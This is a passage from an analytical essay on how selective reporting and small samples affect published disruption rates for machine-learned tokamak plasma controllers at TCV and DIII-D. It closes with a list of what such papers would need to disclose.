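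A change in current of about a sixth thus more than doubled the disruption rate. Six shots would often be too few to show such an increase. A group of six would have two or fewer disruptions 90% of the time if the true rate were 20%, and 34% of the time if it were 50%. A team that changed both the controller and the current could not separate their effects with a handful of shots.

### A fairer comparison

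Sonker and colleagues come closest to a matched reference group. Their 61 earlier shots had a similar safety-factor profile, high pressure and microwave heating that operators aimed by hand. Tearing modes occurred in 47 of those shots (77%) and in four of the eight new ones. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.19 for the difference, which supports the team's warning about significance. The exact interval for the new rate runs from 16% to 84% and includes the earlier rate.

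The test shots and the 61 earlier reference shots are imperfectly matched, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The team started from shot 180636, an earlier plasma with a tearing mode, and first checked that the mode came back. This made the test harder than an average reference shot would have been. But the reference shots came from different experiments, and the machine's hardware and walls change over the years.

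A stronger design would randomly assign shots in one session to conventional or learned control, with the same pressure target. Each shot would count in its assigned group, even if a tearing mode appeared before the handover. This would remove immortal time bias, as would comparing only plasmas still free of tearing modes at the usual handover time.

Even a randomized comparison can have too few shots. With three shots of each kind, the most extreme result, in which every conventional shot disrupts and no learned-control shot does, gives a two-sided p-value of only 0.10. With four of each, it gives 0.03.

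Real differences are rarely all-or-nothing, so a team would need more shots. If the true disruption rates were 90% and 33%, about as far apart as they appeared in the tearing-avoidance session, the team would need roughly 13 shots of each kind for a four-in-five chance of a significant result. Detecting an improvement from 77% to 50%, like the one Sonker and colleagues saw for tearing modes, would take about 56 shots of each kind, or 14 two-hour sessions at eight shots per session.

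## How does the choice of published shots affect the figures?

The intervals in the last section are calculated as if the published shots were a fair sample. If the sample is biased, a disruption rate can be wrong by tens of percentage points, which can make a controller look better or worse than it is. No test on the published shots alone can correct this error.

### Where shots drop out

A shot can disappear from the record at six points, and the learned-control work has an example of each.

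| Point | Documented example |
|---|---|
| Never run after simulation tests | Degrave and colleagues checked their networks in simulation before using them on TCV |
| Lost before the handover | Plasmas in the tearing-avoidance session that developed a tearing mode before the network started |
| Used for debugging | Two of the nine TCV ramp-downs |
| Run but not described | The early TCV runs with radial instabilities, before the 2026 paper's named shots |
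| Described, but scored only while under control | TCV shot 77505, whose accuracy figures stop before the disruption |
| Dropped from later summaries | The two disruptions in the tearing-avoidance session |

One purpose of simulation is to reject bad controllers. During training, the networks of Degrave and colleagues issued partly random commands to explore. The team removed the randomness for the real shots and monitored how well this fixed version performed before using it on the machine. A disruption rate on TCV is therefore a fair rate for networks that have passed such a check. A laboratory that wants to train its own network would also need to know how many networks failed the check.

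Plasmas lost before the handover distort the figures only when authors count them in the comparison group, which produces the immortal time bias described earlier.

Scoring only the controlled period is a reasonable way to measure accuracy. In the basic TCV demonstration, the scored period starts about 13 milliseconds after the handover, which gives the network about 130 commands to settle. But readers can easily mistake a low error, like the one in shot 77505, for proof of a good shot.

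Shots that a team ran but never described are the most serious gap. Suppose that authors describe a fraction $r_d$ of the shots that disrupted and a fraction $r_s$ of those that survived. If the true disruption rate is $p$, the published shots will show a rate $p'$ given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{r_d}{r_s} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 40% of shots disrupt, and authors describe half of the survivors but only a fifth of the disruptions, the disruption rate among published shots is about 21%. Publishing more shots chosen in the same way would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 40%. Authors can also describe a larger share of disruptions than of survivors, so that $r_d/r_s$ exceeds 1. This may have happened in the tearing-avoidance article, which describes both disrupted learned-control shots but perhaps only two of four survivors.

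### One session, three accounts

The 2024 article by Seo and colleagues reports one disruption under learned control, shot 193277, in the main text and the other, shot 193282, in the methods. The methods also state that only these two shots disrupted once the network was in use. The abstract mentions neither disruption and reports that the controller kept the tearing likelihood under a given threshold.

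Part of the same team later wrote a two-page conference synopsis. In it, Rothstein and colleagues keep the successful shot, which was controlled with a threshold of 0.5, and compare it with one stable and one unstable reference. They add that the network sustained the pressure with less beam power than the reference. They mention that the team trained several controllers with different levels of caution, but leave out that the plasma disrupted under the most cautious one. They conclude that the work "successfully stabilized previously unstable reference shots".

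The third account is a public summary, the Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025). It mentions no individual shots or disruptions under learned control, only that the controller "successfully maintained plasma stability" in difficult conditions. It describes the network as adjusting the magnetic fields and does not mention the beams. A reader who had only this summary could not make sense of shot 193277, because the clamp in that shot acted on beam power. The summary also credits the algorithm with "eliminating the need for manual tuning", whereas Seo and colleagues write that more experiments and fine-tuning are necessary.

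| Account | Learned-control shots shown | Disruptions under learned control |
|---|---|---|
| Article, abstract only | None individually | Not mentioned |
| Article, full text | 4 | 2 |
| Conference synopsis | 1 | Not mentioned |
| Public summary | None individually | Not mentioned |

Nobody concealed the disruptions, since both later accounts cite the article. The synopsis also had to fit a second controller into its two pages, but adding "two of the controlled shots disrupted" would have taken only six words. Someone compiling disruption rates from synopses would enter zero out of one for this session. That looks like a clean record, but its exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 97.5%, so it provides almost no information about the disruption rate.

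### What a gap in the shot numbers can show

Tokamak shots are numbered in order, so readers can sometimes work out the maximum number that could be missing from a paper. The 2023 coil-control paper includes TCV shots 77501 and 77505. Only three numbers fall between them, so the team can have left out at most three attempts there. Between 77505 and 77620 there are 114, too many for the limit to be useful.

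Readers cannot tell from a gap in the shot numbers who ran the missing shots, whether they produced a plasma or how they ended. Gaps also don't limit how many shots could be missing at either end of a session, because a team may have started before the first shot it names or continued after the last. Gaps are even harder to interpret when a team tests its controller at the end of another group's shot, as Subbotin and colleagues did with their DIII-D shape controller. Any of the 12 shot numbers between 201382 and 201395 could be both another group's experiment and a test of the network.

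Shot numbers are much more useful when a paper also makes a statement about the whole session. Seo and colleagues account for every disruption from shot 193277 on, so shots 193278 and 193279, which they don't describe, cannot have disrupted if they were plasmas from this session.

The paper on the 2023 TCV experiment has no such statement. It describes four shots, one of which disrupted. The table shows how the disruption rate would change if the team had run more shots than the paper describes.

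| Undescribed shots | Rate if all of them survived | Rate if all of them disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | 11% | 67% |

If all three numbers between 77501 and 77505 were further attempts, for example, the true rate could be anything from 14% to 57%. In general, with $n$ shots described and $u$ left out, the distance between the two extremes is

$$\frac{u}{n+u},$$

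which is the share of all shots that the paper leaves out. For a paper that describes half of its shots, the range is 50 percentage points wide, whether it describes four or four hundred.

Claims of a low disruption rate are particularly sensitive to unreported disruptions. A team needs 59 clean shots to put its rate below 5%. If it also had one disruption that it didn't report, the correct upper limit would be 7.7%. With three unreported disruptions the limit would be about 12%, and with five about 16%.

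### Can outsiders check?

Degrave and colleagues released the TCV data behind their figures, so anyone can recalculate the errors for those shots. Seo and colleagues offer their data on reasonable request to the corresponding author. Either arrangement suits a reader who wants to check a published curve, but this section is mostly about shots without one. To check those, an outsider needs the machine's own records.

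Outsiders can apply for access to DIII-D, which General Atomics' *DIII-D National Fusion Facility* page describes as open to all interested potential users, whatever their nationality or institution. The Fusion Data Platform, which provides tools for searching and processing DIII-D data, directs non-users to become DIII-D users first. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), which presents a learned simulator of whole DIII-D shots, states that its team may not release the training data to people who have not signed a user agreement, and that every DIII-D publication goes through internal review. An outsider could therefore probably count the shots in a session, but would need the laboratory's review before publishing the count.

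Nakkina, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge*, released about 9,000 DIII-D shots for a machine-learning competition, and anyone can access them without DIII-D credentials. Each file covers the complete shot and includes the plasma current, which should show whether the plasma ended gradually or abruptly. An easy first check would be to look for shots 193278 and 193279 in this collection or in its published lists of dropped shots. The files as described contain coil currents but no beam power or controller commands, so they would not show a clamp like the one in 193277.

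Neither this collection nor the one used in *IGNITE* can show how often shots normally disrupt. Nakkina and colleagues started from the laboratory's list of "good" shots and required at least 50 magnetic reconstructions per shot. A typical shot has about 300, but plasmas lost very early would often have fewer than 50. To select successful shots, *IGNITE* excluded those in which the correlation between the actual and planned plasma current was below 0.8. That filter presumably removes many early aborts along with the disruptions, since an early shutdown also departs from the plan. It may keep some plasmas that disrupted late in the ramp-down, when the current had already followed the plan for most of the shot.

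It is unclear whether outsiders can read the shot logs for TCV and KSTAR. The International Atomic Energy Agency is building a central catalogue of fusion experiments. *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project* (Gahle and Barbarino, 2026) lists the machines whose records the catalogue holds or is adding: MAST in Britain, LHD in Japan and Alcator C-Mod in the United States, with HL-2A in China to follow. TCV, DIII-D and KSTAR are not on the list, although researchers from the institutes that run them belong to the wider project. Those institutes might still grant a request for records.

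MAST shows that shot records can be more open. The UK Atomic Energy Authority lets other software query its shot log directly, and the IAEA catalogue stays synchronised with it. *TokaMark* (2026) presents an open set of 14 prediction tasks built on MAST data. If a team ran a learned controller on a machine with such a log, others could almost certainly detect a shot missing from its published results.

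### Reporting bias in machine learning for physics

There seems to be no study of reporting bias in learned tokamak control. The nearest evidence comes from the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned solver was faster, four reported that it was slower, and two reported similar or mixed results.

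McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 papers reporting that a learned method beat a conventional one had used a weak baseline. A common fault was to compare the run time of a rough learned solution with that of a highly accurate conventional one, although the conventional solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, the conventional method did better in seven. The incomplete ramp-downs used as controls at TCV were also a weak baseline.

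McGreivy and Hakim's most direct evidence on selective reporting compares the 76 articles that claimed wins with a random sample of 60 articles that used a type of learned solver known to be slower than standard methods. Speed relative to a standard solver appeared in 80% of abstracts in the first group but only 8% in the second, and only 12% of articles in the second group reported it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that researchers highlight speed when it is good and seldom report it when it is bad. Some of the difference may arise because researchers who never set out to build a fast solver have little reason to time it. McGreivy and Hakim call their results evidence of reporting bias rather than proof.

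They also examined a random sample of abstracts. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. This measure misses failures that a paper reports only in its main text. The tearing-avoidance article would count as purely positive, though its text describes two lost plasmas and gives a cause for each. Abstracts probably make a field look more one-sided than its full papers do, but many readers see only the abstract.

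Nick McGreivy's essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* describes switching to machine learning in 2018 as a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton. McGreivy tried to build on results that looked impressive and found that the methods worked much less well than advertised. This is one researcher's experience, but it shows a harm that percentages don't measure, because other people plan their work around published successes.

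*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites studies of other fields alongside the fluid-flow review. In one analysis of more than 4,600 papers from several disciplines, the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Another study found positive results in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. Researchers may choose the registered format for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to attribute all 52 percentage points to that choice.

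Applying any of these percentages to tokamaks would be a mistake. McGreivy and Hakim excluded control problems from their review. Failures should also be harder to hide on a tokamak, because each shot takes place in a shared control room and leaves a numbered record, while a solver's author can rerun a test in private until it works. But a team can still choose not to mention a failure, and the pressure to show that machine learning works is probably much the same in both fields.

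Shared challenge problems, which McGreivy and Hakim recommend, can help with part of this. The competition run by Nakkina and colleagues scores every entry on shots the entrants have not seen, and the organisers have promised to publish a report on the negative result if no entry reaches the required accuracy. This works for reconstructing a plasma from stored measurements, but replaying old shots cannot fully test a controller, because it changes the plasma it controls.

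### Three replies

These papers can reasonably be defended as proofs of concept, which is what Seo and colleagues call theirs. A single good shot is enough to prove that a network can hold a certain plasma, and a team that claims only this need not report a disruption rate. This defence doesn't apply when anyone uses the same shots as evidence of reliability, as Seo and colleagues do when they argue that the many control cycles in each shot support "the reliability of the control scheme".

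Machine time is also scarce. DIII-D allocates it by merit review, and a team that loses a plasma may have no chance to repeat the shot and find out why. This explains why samples are small and why authors hesitate to publish failures they don't understand. But it is a poor reason for an incomplete list, because adding a row to a table uses no machine time and, if anything, scarcity makes each shot more worth recording.

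Third, some losses had nothing to do with the controller. This is probably true of shot 193282. But authors decide which losses to set aside after seeing them, and McGreivy and Hakim argue that this is where freedom over analysis and reporting becomes a problem. Seo and colleagues handled it well by reporting the shot and then explaining the loss, which leaves readers free to disagree. Teams could go further and set their rules for excluding shots beforehand. DIII-D already reviews proposals before it grants machine time, so a paragraph in the proposal would be enough.

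### What a paper would need to disclose

For each protective system, the intervention rate is

$$\frac{\text{learned-control shots in which the system acted}}{\text{learned-control shots in which it was able to act}}.$$

To let readers calculate this rate, and the disruption rate beside it, a paper would need to give at least:

- the number of every shot in the experiment, including debugging shots and plasmas lost before the handover
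- the handover time in each shot, or the time at which a learned trajectory began
- the planned end, the actual end and its time, with the definition of "disruption" that the team used
- the clamps, inhibits, fallbacks, supervisory shutdowns and mitigation systems that were able to act in each shot, and their settings
- every occasion on which one of them acted, which the team can find by comparing requested with delivered commands and checking the protection logs
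- any shot left out of an average or a test, with the reason and whether the team chose the rule before or after seeing the result

For the tearing-avoidance session, all of this would fit in a table of about 17 rows.
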